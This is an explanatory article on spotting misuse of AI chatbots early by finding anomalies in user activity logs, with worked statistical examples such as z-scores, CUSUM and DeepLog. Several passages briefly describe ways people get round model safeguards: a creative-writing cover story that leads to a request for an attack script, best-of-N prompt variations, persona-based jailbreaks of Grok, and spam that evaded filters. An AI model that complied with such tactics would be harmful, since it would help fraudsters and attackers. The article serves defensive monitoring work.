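# Detecting AI misuse early from anomalies in user activity logs

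## Misuse, activity logs and the limits of fixed rules

Anomaly detection is a way to find trouble without first having a description of it. A system builds a model of normal activity and flags new activity that differs from it by more than a set amount. Banks use it on card payments, and companies use it on their own networks. Firms that run AI services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Microsoft with the models it offers through Azure, could use it on their customers' activity, because they keep records of what each customer asked for and what the model produced. It could catch misuse early if someone who starts using a chatbot for fraud behaves differently enough, and soon enough, for the provider to notice before much harm is done. Providers already use fixed rules to detect misuse, so anomaly detection should be compared with those rules.

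### What counts as misuse

Misuse means a person using an AI service to cause harm or to break the provider's usage policy. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way, as use that violates an application's intended purpose, its governing policies or the law. Misuse does not include faults in the model itself or AI agents going wrong without anyone asking them to.

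Fraud text is the most mundane example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network running "pig butchering" scams, in which the fraudster builds up a victim's trust before taking their money. The network often targeted American men in their forties in the medical professions, replying to their posts about golf. It used ChatGPT to make its messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), a summary of the same report, also describes accounts whose owners posed as law firms and US officials. OpenAI found these cases and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many it missed.

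Attacks on computer systems are a second example. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who proposes a creative-writing game, asks how a master thief in the story would explain SQL injection (a way of inserting unauthorized commands into a database query), and then asks for a working script so that the character can "test" it. The third example is sexual images of real people. Someone uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks an image model to undress her. The request may look a lot like an ordinary fashion edit, but it is harmful because she is a real person who never agreed to it.

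Content that passes a provider's filters can still violate its policy. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, for example, applies to all customer inputs and outputs, whatever the filter settings. Policies also have gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject.

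### One user's log

An interaction log records, in time order, a user's requests, the system's replies and its tool calls (actions the model takes in other software, such as a web search), along with data such as time, volume and payment. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default.

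The account in this invented extract belongs to a small shop that sells garden furniture. It normally makes about a dozen requests a day, all in office hours.

| Time | Request, shortened | Requests that day | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:02 | Rewrite this description of a garden chair | 11 | 0.01 |
| Tue 15:30 | Explain to my staff how to spot a phishing email | 14 | 0.08 |
| Wed 02:13 | Translate catalogue item 212 into German | 412 | 0.01 |
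| Thu 11:05 | Write a warm message to a widower who posts about sailing | 12 | 0.03 |
| Thu 11:20 | Make it sound like a native speaker | 12 | 0.02 |
| Fri 11:15 | Add a line about how well my investments are doing | 13 | 0.06 |

The content score comes from a classifier and runs from 0 (harmless) to 1. On Wednesday the owner was up late because the shop was about to open in Germany, and on Thursday somebody with access to the account began a romance scam, but the log records neither fact.

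### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A provider can apply a fixed rule to a request, score its content with a trained classifier, or compare it with the activity expected from that user.

A fixed rule, or rule-based restriction, refuses or flags any request that meets a condition set in advance. Examples include blocked phrases, rate limits and banned request types. Suppose the provider of the invented account flags the phrase "phishing email" and any account that makes more than 1,000 requests in a day. The phrase rule fires on Tuesday, when the owner is trying to protect her staff. The volume rule never fires, and the scam goes through.

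Fixed rules still have advantages. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a comparison of ways to monitor security logs, used the Wazuh monitoring system as its rule-based baseline. Wazuh's rule 5710 fires when someone tries to log in under a username that does not exist, and it produced 644 alerts in the test. Anyone who reads such an alert knows why it fired. Rules are also very cheap to run. *CodeAD* (2025), a paper on finding software faults in logs, cites an estimate that processing one hour of logs, or 200 million lines, with OpenAI's GPT-4 could cost $60,000. A fixed rule needs no language model. One threshold rule the paper gives as an example checks whether a component has logged more than 50 errors in a minute, which an ordinary program can do by counting. According to the same paper, many large cloud companies still rely on simple handwritten rules.

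Rules can cover more than blocked phrases. In *Trackly*, Haque, Rahman and Sarker (2026) describe a commercial-style platform whose rules look for logins from a new device, "impossible travel" (two logins too far apart for anyone to have made the journey in the time between them), bot-like bursts of activity, and several accounts on one internet address. They call this rule-based anomaly detection, which blurs the distinction between rules and anomaly detection. The new-device check depends on the user's past logins, but it is still a rule because a person had to decide beforehand that new devices should be flagged.

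The main weakness of fixed rules is that someone has to foresee the misuse. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had built its guidelines and detection around the risks that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content and malware. It then stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading texts, but a pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to suspect that short posts, which boost engagement with misleading content, might be the greater risk.

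Misusers can also change whatever a rule looks for. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports on AkiraBot, a spam tool that rotated the web domains it advertised. It also had an OpenAI model write a unique message each time, so a filter that looks for repeated text had nothing to match. The activity went unnoticed for four months, and OpenAI closed the account only after an outside security firm reported it.

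A content classifier avoids part of this problem. It learns from labelled examples and scores each text or image for how likely it is to belong to a banned category, so a new wording does not necessarily defeat it. Microsoft scores prompts and outputs this way in real time and filters them at thresholds. But the categories still come from past abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) traces the moderation of online platforms from searches for bad words, through classifiers that needed thousands of hand-labelled examples, to language models that can apply a written policy directly. According to the paper, the classifiers fell behind because abuse changed faster than people could label it. Language models reduce the labelling, but running a large one on every post is often too slow and expensive. Classifiers have a more basic problem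 with the garden shop's log, where each of the scammer's requests is innocent on its own and scores below 0.1.

An anomaly detector models normal activity and flags departures from it. Its model of normal, the baseline, may come from the user's own past or from similar users. The appeal is that nobody has to describe the misuse first. A detector run on the shop's request counts and working hours would raise a false alarm on Wednesday, when the account made 412 requests, against a usual dozen, in the middle of the night. It would then miss the fraud on Thursday and Friday, when the volume and hours are normal. A detector that compared subject matter would do better, because this account had never before written to a widower, but it would also flag harmless new subjects, such as the owner's first attempt at a wedding speech.

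A detector can measure how statistically unusual an activity is, but someone has to judge whether it is harmful. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combines anomaly scores with ratings from domain experts into a single risk score, and reports that this makes finding abuse in its data ten times more effective. That is encouraging for anyone who has to sort through many anomalies, but it does not measure whether the abuse was found any sooner. Using expert ratings also brings back some of the need to anticipate misuse, which anomaly detection was meant to remove.

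In practice, providers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to the OECD, lists classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Microsoft says its Azure service uses classifiers to rate the severity of harmful content and a second system to score each customer's pattern of use. The score gives more weight to frequent or severe harm and to conduct that appears deliberate, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's restrictions.

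These descriptions are far from proof that anomaly detection already works on AI services. They come from the providers themselves, and Microsoft's page gives no error rates. The patterns on that page also rely on content that a classifier has already marked as harmful, or on behaviour that someone has already named. Such a system would probably find very little evidence of misuse in an account like the garden shop's, where all the scores are low.

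### From intrusion detection to AI services

The idea of detecting misuse from activity logs is decades older than chatbots. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of activity on it, could reveal misuse. Staff reading these logs by hand could get through only a sample. In 1985 the research institute SRI, with US Navy funding, set out to build IDES, the first system to combine statistical and rule-based techniques in one application.

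Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, presented at a conference in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987. The detection system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, matches every new audit record with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports any anomaly. Her working hypothesis was that a security violation shows up as abnormal use of the monitored system. The garden shop's log is a small counterexample, and the hypothesis's reliability has been a persistent problem for the field ever since.

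Later researchers changed what they profiled. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, left users aside and recorded the short sequences of requests that running programs make to the operating system. They collected normal behaviour both by exercising the programs artificially and by tracing them in live use, and found that the sequences separated normal from abnormal running well for several common UNIX programs. Companies also turned the method on their own staff. An employee who steals files logs in with a valid password, so there is no break-in to detect and only the activity itself can give the theft away. Security firms now sell such monitoring as "user and entity behaviour analytics". (In the older literature "misuse detection" means matching activity against known attacks, which is closer to what this section calls a rule.)

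Misuse is probably harder to detect in AI services than in any of these cases. A UNIX program makes a fairly narrow range of calls, whereas a chatbot's customer may legitimately ask about almost anything, in any order. Zhang and colleagues concede that a legitimate complex instruction may be indistinguishable from a malicious one, so stricter detection lets fewer attacks through but makes the service worse for honest users.

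They still argue for monitoring the application as a whole. Testers who attack a system before release can try only what they think of at the time. Guardrails, the filters around a model, check individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, and cannot detect a threat spread across the whole workflow. No amount of training makes a model perfect. Failures will therefore happen in service, they argue, and operators should keep logs to detect and reconstruct each one, as security teams already do for ordinary computers.

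The case for keeping such logs seems strong, but the case for anomaly detection is weaker because this is a position paper and tests no detector. Some of its proposed signals do measure distance from normal, such as how much a request differs from typical harmless ones. For misuse by users, however, the main signals are near-copies of requests that the model has already refused and sudden shifts in a session's apparent purpose. Someone had to think of these signals in advance, as with fixed rules, so they amount to rules that span several requests, though they may well be good ones.

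### Earlier than what?

Whether anomaly detectors flag misuse "earlier" has no answer until three things are fixed.

Time to detection is the time, or the number of user actions, between the first act of misuse and the first flag. Lead time is how much earlier one detector flags the same misuse than another does, so it depends partly on the rule used for comparison. Suppose the shop's provider had a rule against messages to strangers that mention investment returns. That rule would flag the misuse on Friday at 11:15, while a detector of unusual subject matter would flag it on Thursday at 11:05, a lead of 24 hours and 10 minutes. If the provider had no relevant rule, any detector that ever flagged the misuse would come out ahead, so the comparison would not be very informative. A fairer comparison is with the rules that a competent provider would actually have had at the time, including those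 it would have added as cases came to light.

If a rule already describes the misuse exactly, it flags the first offending request, and an anomaly detector can at best match it. The detector can catch misuse earlier only when nobody has described that misuse yet, or when it shows only across many requests. Even then, the misuser's activity must differ from the baseline in something the detector measures, and sceptics doubt that this happens often enough.

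Early detection has to be weighed against false alarms, because a detector could catch every misuser early by flagging every account on its first day. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users, sessions or requests that a detector flags. On a service with a million legitimate daily users, a rate of 5% per day means 50,000 people are wrongly flagged every day, while real misusers may be rare. A detector that catches misuse 24 hours before a fixed rule does is useful if the two wrongly flag about the same number of people. If the detector wrongly flags fifty times as many, the provider could perhaps have gained the same lead by loosening the rule.

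## Choosing which records to keep and whom to compare

The garden shop's provider could have recorded less about each request, or much more, and it could have compared the shop with its own past or with other shops. These choices determine much of what a detector can find, whichever algorithm it uses.

### Requests, sessions, accounts and groups

The first choice is the unit that the detector scores as normal or abnormal. The smallest unit is a single request. Scoring single requests works when one message reveals the harm, such as an explicit request for a phishing email, and it is fast because no evidence has to accumulate. It fails against the shop's scammer, whose requests look harmless individually.

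A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, and the model does not carry its context into the next session. Scoring whole sessions could expose a user who uses creative writing as a cover, with a story about a master thief that leads up to a request for a working attack script. A user can avoid this detection by starting a new session for each step.

Grouping records by account brings those sessions together. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Even if the attacker starts a new session for each variation, the account's records include every attempt. But accounts only roughly correspond to people, since at least two people used the shop's account and one fraudster may own ten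 accounts.

Payment methods and devices can tie those ten accounts together. If a provider closes an account for fraud and a new one appears an hour later on the same card, the provider has reason to suspect the new account before it does anything. But families share laptops, and a company may pay for its whole staff with one card. The largest unit to compare is a group of accounts linked by payment details, similar text or matching hours of activity. Examining the whole group gives the provider the best chance of finding a campaign in which each account does only a little.

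Larger units usually need more time, and the evidence can be harder to spot in them. The scammer's two requests on Thursday were a sixth of the shop's activity that day, but they would be a tiny fraction of a large company's.

### Signals

The next choice is what to measure about each unit. The examples in this table are invented.

| Signal | Change that might indicate misuse | Innocent explanation |
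|---|---|---|
| Volume and timing | A shop that makes a dozen requests a day makes 412 at night | It is about to open in Germany |
| Length and cost | Prompts grow from two lines to fifty pages | The customer has started uploading contracts |
| Refusals and retries | The model refuses, and the user sends thirty rewordings in ten minutes | The model wrongly refused a nurse's question about overdoses |
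| Topic | A furniture shop starts writing to widowers | The owner is writing to a bereaved friend |
| Tool calls | An agent that normally opens one customer record opens all of them | The company is doing its annual audit |
| Account data | A new account uses the card of one closed for fraud | The card belongs to the fraudster's spouse |

Refusals record only the attempts that failed, although they look like the most direct evidence of bad intent. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied over a million posts from public threads on X involving Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot. They observed users getting round Grok's safety training with simple methods, such as having it adopt a persona or match their tone. A user who succeeds this way on the first attempt will have no refusals in the log.

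Counts of what an account opens can be much more informative. *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide from the business software company Salesforce, describes a fictional employee called Emma Martin who plans to take customer data to her next job. Her account normally reads about 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily count varies) of about 36. One day it reads 4,151, which is 111 standard deviations above her average. The example concerns ordinary office software, but the same count would work for an AI agent's tool calls. Such a large jump is also very easy to detect. If she had taken an extra 50 rows a day, she would have had the same amount of data in under three months while staying less than 1.5 standard deviations above her average.

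Measuring topic takes more machinery. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a language model produces from a piece of text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, even when they share no words. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. A chair description might be (0.9, 0.1), a German catalogue entry (0.8, 0.2) and a message to a widower (0.1, 0.9). The chair description has a similarity of 0.99 with the catalogue entry and 0.22 with the message. A detector could compare each new request with the most similar of the user's earlier ones and flag it if the similarity fell below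 a set level.

Migliarini and colleagues used embeddings and software called BERTopic to group whole threads by subject, and found 1,112 topics. The most frequent were mainly political and social disputes, including Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. So a question about vaccine ingredients would be ordinary for a Grok user but odd for the garden shop. Embeddings capture subject much better than purpose, so a lesson on spotting phishing emails and a request to write one may have similar embeddings.

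### Detecting abuse without reading prompts

Volume, timing, cost, tool calls and account data are cheaper and less intrusive to use than topic signals because the provider doesn't have to process what users write. They also remain available when the provider has promised not to keep the text. But they can miss a scam, as in the garden shop example.

The best-known recent example of the second approach comes from Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets client companies build their own AI agents. In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, two of the company's security data scientists, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), described a detector that reduces 1.8 million agent prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading customers' prompts. The details below come from a third party's summary of the transcript, published with the same title.

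Salesforce treats prompts as its clients' data and does not inspect them, so the detector uses records of what the agents do, such as how often an agent queries the database in a session, what proportion of the data it reads, and whether it opens sensitive or rarely used fields. The detector scores each session by how far it departs from separate baselines for the user, the agent and the client organization. Adding the agent baseline produced far fewer false alarms than user baselines alone, because agents behave more predictably than people.

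The team also found that some plausible signals were worthless. It built a score for the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write elaborate ones, but dropped it because the agents write the queries themselves. The early logs also recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so nobody could tell a busy user from a hijacked agent.

The reduction from 1.8 million prompts to 30 alerts shows very little about how well the detector works, because picking 30 sessions at random would shrink the number just as much. The speakers also recommended tuning a detector to produce the desired number of alerts, so the figure may partly reflect how many alerts the staff can investigate. Judging the detector requires its recall (the share of real misuse that it flags) and its precision (the share of its flags that are real misuse). The summary gives neither, so how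 much misuse the detector misses is unknown. Salesforce was still scoring past alerts as right or wrong, and it planned to have a team stage attacks before letting the system shut down sessions automatically.

The detector is also still slow. It ran in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to flag a session. Salesforce similarly warns in the guide to its general event logs that some of its anomaly alerts take hours, and it advises customers who want to block known risky behaviour as it happens to use fixed rules.

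A monitoring system can also fall between reading content and not reading it. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the abstract of a talk on a related proof of concept, lists more than 30 features drawn from system logs, along with signals from the filters around the model, such as toxicity scores. The method groups agents with similar behaviour and looks for those that deviate. It seems a sensible compromise, since a classifier processes each prompt and outputs a score, and no analyst needs to read the prompt itself.

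### The user's own past or other users

Salesforce's guide describes comparing each account with its own history. This suits people with settled but unusual habits, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day and would look alarming compared with the average customer. The method fails when someone opens an account to commit fraud, because the account has no honest history to compare against. It also raises false alarms when honest people change jobs, so the guide suggests resetting the baseline when that happens.

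The alternative is to compare users with their peers. The guide sorts accounts by behaviour into normal users, power users, administrators and integration accounts (software that links one system to another). Steady traffic at three in the morning is normal for an integration account but strange for a salesperson. Peer comparison can be used from an account's first day, but it depends on sorting accounts into the right groups. A fraudster who automates his messages might be grouped with the integration accounts, where round-the-clock activity would not stand out.

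Sorting users is probably harder for a general chatbot than for office software, where staff have job titles and permissions. The chatbot's provider may know only that the garden shop is a small business on a monthly plan, and the same is true of thousands of firms that do different things.

Most users may have only a short history of activity. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges on X between March and May 2025 in which users tagged Grok in a post. Of these users, 76.8% prompted it only once, and just 1.46% did so five times or more. A detector that required five earlier prompts to judge the next one would be useless for nearly everyone in the data. Monitoring only the heaviest users would not help much either, since the top 1% accounted for just 8.56% of the activity.

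These figures probably overstate one-time use. The researchers collected a random sample of Grok's replies, and if a sample includes one exchange in ten, someone who prompted Grok ten times will appear once on average. The period also began on the day Grok's integration into X took effect, when many people were presumably trying it out. Tagging a bot in public is also different from keeping a private account for work, so I would not apply the percentages to ChatGPT or Claude, but any service with many casual users will have some version of the problem.

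Anomalies are harder to detect reliably before an account has built up a history. Salesforce warns its analysts to expect noisy alerts for about a new agent's first 14 days. Someone who knows about such a period can finish their misuse within it and then open another account. For new accounts, a provider has to rely mainly on peer baselines, account data and the content itself.

### Retention, privacy and access

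A baseline also depends on how long records are kept. Salesforce's guide describes searching 180 days of event logs. OpenAI usually keeps records for 30 days, which is long enough to learn that a shop works office hours but not that it gets busy every spring.

Flagged material can last much longer. Anthropic keeps chats that its systems flag as policy violations for up to two years, and the associated classifier scores for up to seven. That makes sense for enforcement, but it skews the evidence available for building detectors toward misuse that earlier systems already caught.

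OpenAI lets approved customers of its API (the interface through which developers use its models) exclude their prompts and responses from its abuse-monitoring logs, and makes those customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies. Its automated checks still run on this traffic, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. They could catch an explicit request for malware, but not a pattern of misuse spread over a week.

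Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the two companies responded to this gap differently. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, including for most business customers who previously had none. It argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. If the system works, it would remove much of the conflict between privacy and account-level detection, but the announcement gives no detection rates. Staff also cannot check an alert against the text unless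 the customer agrees to share it.

Resellers and app developers can also hide individual users from the provider. If a company builds a homework app on someone else's model, thousands of pupils may reach the provider through one account. Unless the app passes on an identifier for each pupil, the provider can only model the app as a whole, and one person's misuse is lost in the total traffic. Cloud platforms can also split a user's records. Retained data from Anthropic's Claude stays with Amazon when customers use Amazon Bedrock and with Google when they use Google Cloud, so someone who misused Claude through both would leave only part of their history with each company.

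Finally, a provider must decide who may connect a suspicious pattern to a person. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains under the new policy. A few approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a similar division for Clio, its tool for summarizing how people use Claude. Research runs produce only anonymous, aggregated results, while a few authorized staff can trace the results of safety runs to individual accounts. A provider might learn about a new kind of scam from anonymous results, but it needs traceable results to stop the scam.

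### What the public datasets leave out

Outside researchers cannot use providers' private logs, so they often rely on public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, gathered through public chatbot services. Migliarini and colleagues count 204,736 users in it, or about five conversations each on average. Their own collection, GrokSet, has 182,707 threads from X between March and early October 2025. Its threads can include several people, unlike WildChat's one-on-one conversations between a user and the model.

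Either could help a researcher study how topics shift within a conversation, but both are poor substitutes for a provider's interaction log because they lack payment records and any list of accounts that a provider confirmed as misusers. GrokSet also has no private chats, which is presumably where most people would plan a fraud. Its compilers removed threads with fewer than two turns and replaced users' names with tokens. They distribute post identifiers rather than text, so users of the dataset have to fetch the posts from X, and posts deleted in the meantime will probably be missing.

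Deletions matter more in studying misuse than in studying most subjects. Bobek and colleagues dropped exchanges from their sample when they could not retrieve one side, sometimes because a post was deleted or an account was restricted. Some of those accounts may have been ones that a misuse detector should learn to find.

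## Forecasting a user's activity and flagging departures

Once a provider has chosen a signal and decided whom to compare a user with, it must decide when the user's activity is too far from normal. A common approach is to use the baseline to forecast what the user will do next, and to flag the user when the forecast is badly wrong. The forecast is of normal activity, so it doesn't predict who will commit misuse. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, calls anomaly detection "reactive" because it usually flags abnormal behaviour already in the log.

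### From a forecast to a z-score

Take an invented account that makes about 40 requests a day. The detector forecasts 40 for today. At the end of the day it subtracts the forecast from the number of requests the account really made, which gives the forecast residual. It then divides the residual by its usual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the account's past residuals, which is 8 here. The result is z:

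z_t = (x_t − f_t) / s

where x_t is the count on day t, f_t is the forecast and s is the spread. A day with 56 requests has a residual of 16 and a z of 2. The detector flags the account if z passes a limit. A common limit is 3, which this account would reach at 64 requests.

Dividing by the spread lets the provider use one limit for very different accounts. Sixteen extra requests are unusual for this account but would be normal for a call centre whose daily count moves by hundreds. The same calculation works for any number in the log, such as refusals or customer records opened.

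If the residuals follow a bell curve, a limit of 3 standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by the statistical software maker SigmaXL. Flagging only unusually high counts would halve that rate, but a provider with a million daily users would still get about 1,350 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because people have more extreme days than a bell curve implies.

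The forecast itself can be very simple. An exponentially weighted average moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest count:

f_(t+1) = λ x_t + (1 − λ) f_t

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, a day of 56 requests raises the forecast from 40 to 43.2. Older days still count, but each counts for a fifth less with every day that passes. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, another software manual, gives a rule for choosing λ. Setting it to 2/(w + 1) makes the forecast behave much like a plain average of the last w days, so 0.2 corresponds to nine days. The detector needs to store only one number per account to make the forecast, which is convenient for a service with millions of accounts.

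This average does not account for the day of the week. Suppose an office account makes about 40 requests each working day and none at weekends. Its daily average over the whole week is about 29, and the swing between weekdays and weekends raises the spread from 8 to about 19. A Wednesday with 56 requests then has a z of only 1.4. A Sunday with 40 requests, when nobody should be in the office, has a z of 0.6.

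A seasonal model solves this by forecasting Wednesdays from earlier Wednesdays and Sundays from earlier Sundays. It is worth using when activity differs more between days of the week than it usually does between one Wednesday and the next. This office's Sundays have a spread of zero, so the detector also needs a minimum spread to divide by. A seasonal model learns slowly, because thirty days of records contain only four or five of each day of the week.

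More elaborate forecasters include language models. Su, Jin and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to use them in *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* and listed the models' reliance on vast historical datasets among the main obstacles. A language model is probably unnecessary for forecasting one account's daily request count.

### Adding up small departures

Suppose someone starts using the 40-request account for fraud, and the count rises to a steady 56 a day. z is then 2 every day, so a detector with a limit of 3 never flags the account. A z of 2 every day for two weeks is much stronger evidence than a z of 2 on one day, but a detector that judges each day separately doesn't take this into account.

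A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The sum S starts at zero. Each day the detector adds that day's z and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. If the result is negative, it sets S back to zero. It raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. On a normal account z averages about zero, so subtracting k tends to lower S. Without the reset, S could fall far below zero during quiet months, and later misuse would take longer to trigger an alarm.

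Here is the fraud with k = 1 and h = 4, if the forecast stays at 40:

| Day | Requests | z | S | Extra requests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 56 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 56 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 56 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

The alarm comes on day four, after 64 extra requests. (Some versions, including the one in the manual of the software maker JMP, wait until S exceeds h, which would delay this alarm to day five.)

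Real counts vary from day to day, which narrows the gap between the two methods. If the fraudster's count varied around 56 with the same spread of 8, it would exceed 64 on about one day in six. The simple limit would then take about six days on average to flag the account, and the CUSUM a little under five. The CUSUM would also raise far fewer false alarms on normal accounts, so it is still the better detector for this kind of misuse.

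According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the best k is half the shift in z that the provider wants to detect. No other CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift sooner. The fraud shifts z by 2, so k should be 1. But a fraudster who adds only 8 requests a day has a z of 1, which k cancels exactly, so S stays at zero.

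A CUSUM would have caught the careful version of the data thief in Salesforce's fictional example, who took only 50 extra rows a day. Her daily z-score would be about 1.4, so with k = 1 and h = 4 the alarm would come on day 11, after 550 extra rows. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for such small shifts and for gradual changes.

The exponentially weighted average can serve a similar purpose if the detector compares it with a fixed normal level, instead of using it as the forecast, and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. Roberts introduced this type of control chart in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. For the 40-request account and a λ of 0.2, the formula in the SAS manual gives an upper limit of 48. If the account starts making 56 requests a day, the average passes 48 on day four, the same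 day the CUSUM raises its alarm.

Rogue Wave's *EWMA*, a programming manual, warns that the chart detects big shifts more slowly than a limit on single values does. A day of 72 requests, for example, has a z of 4 and breaks the single-value limit at once, but the chart averages it with earlier days, so the average rises only to 46.4. A provider worried about both sudden and gradual misuse would probably want a single-day limit alongside one of the cumulative methods.

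### Predicting the next action

Daily counts don't show the order of events. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) instead forecasts the next event in a log. The idea comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text from the words before it.

DeepLog reduces each log entry to its type by removing the parts that vary, so "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". It then trains an LSTM (a neural network that carries information forward as it reads a sequence) only on logs of normal activity. Given the last few entries (ten by default), the network outputs the probability of each type coming next. DeepLog treats the g most probable types as normal and flags anything else.

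The same method could run on an AI agent that answers a shop's emails. Suppose its log reads: open email, look up order, draft reply, send reply. These are invented predictions for its next action, with g set to 3:

| Next action | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open email | 0.80 | Normal |
| End session | 0.12 | Normal |
| Look up order | 0.05 | Normal |
| Issue refund | 0.02 | Flag |
| Export customer list | 0.01 | Flag |

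If the agent now exports the customer list, the detector flags the export immediately, even though nobody wrote a rule against exports and the day's count of actions is still normal. This makes the method attractive for early detection. However, the detector would also flag a refund, which is legitimate but unusual after a reply. Raising g to 4 would remove that false alarm, but raising it to 5 would make the detector useless because every action would count as normal.

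DeepLog has a separate model for numbers inside the entries, such as the time since the previous entry. The model forecasts each number, and DeepLog flags the entry if the forecast error is much larger than the errors on normal data kept out of training. This is essentially the z-score method with a neural network making the forecast. Du and colleagues slowed down a test system's network twice, and DeepLog flagged both slowdowns.

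### Evidence from server logs

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found tests of forecasting on system and security logs, but none on the user logs of an AI service. The search did not cover older papers, news or companies' own publications, so such a test may exist. The results below all come from logs that computers keep of their own operation, so they are indirect evidence about people using a chatbot.

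Du and colleagues' main test used logs from HDFS, a file-storage system running on more than 200 machines. They trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions and tested it on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal ones. It wrongly flagged 833 of the normal sessions and missed 619 of the abnormal ones. Its F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.96. A much simpler method, which just counted how often one type of log entry followed another, scored 0.94.

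HDFS logs are also very predictable. DeepLog's top prediction was right for 88.9% of normal entries, since the program's code largely fixes their order. A person talking to a chatbot is unlikely to be nearly as predictable, though an agent that repeats the same task all day might come closer.

Later studies suggest that scores like these are too high. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) split the HDFS sessions at random into training and test data and found that 99.95% of the test sessions contained the same number of each type of event as some training session. A detector can do very well on such a test by recognizing repeats. When they put all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, an LSTM's average precision, which measures how well it ranks abnormal sessions above normal ones, fell from 0.999 to 0.627. Their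 LSTM learned from labelled anomalies instead of predicting the next event, but repeated sessions would inflate the scores of either kind of model.

Random splits also let a model train on events that happened after the ones it is tested on. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) measured the effect on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. With a random split, DeepLog had an F-measure of 0.927. When they trained it on the earlier logs and tested it on the later ones, as a real provider would have to, the score fell to 0.426. It still caught 98.8% of the abnormal sequences but flagged 56% of the normal ones, because it treats any type of entry missing from its training data as abnormal.

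Xiao and colleagues found a similar drop for their LSTM on the same supercomputer's logs, from 0.916 to 0.282. Of the 2,746 types of event in those logs, 1,222 first appeared in the later test period. *TriCalRAG* (2026) reports that its own version of DeepLog at first scored 0.913, in a test that mistakenly used normal sequences from the model's training data.

*A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) is more encouraging for sequence models. It compared five detectors on anomalies that depend on context. Only DeepLog and the paper's own deep-learning method detected them reliably, with F-measures of about 0.7, while the three simpler methods missed most of them. The test covered only anomalies that clearly belonged to one type, so less clear-cut ones would probably be harder to detect. A romance scam made up of harmless requests also depends on context, which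 suggests that order and context are worth modelling.

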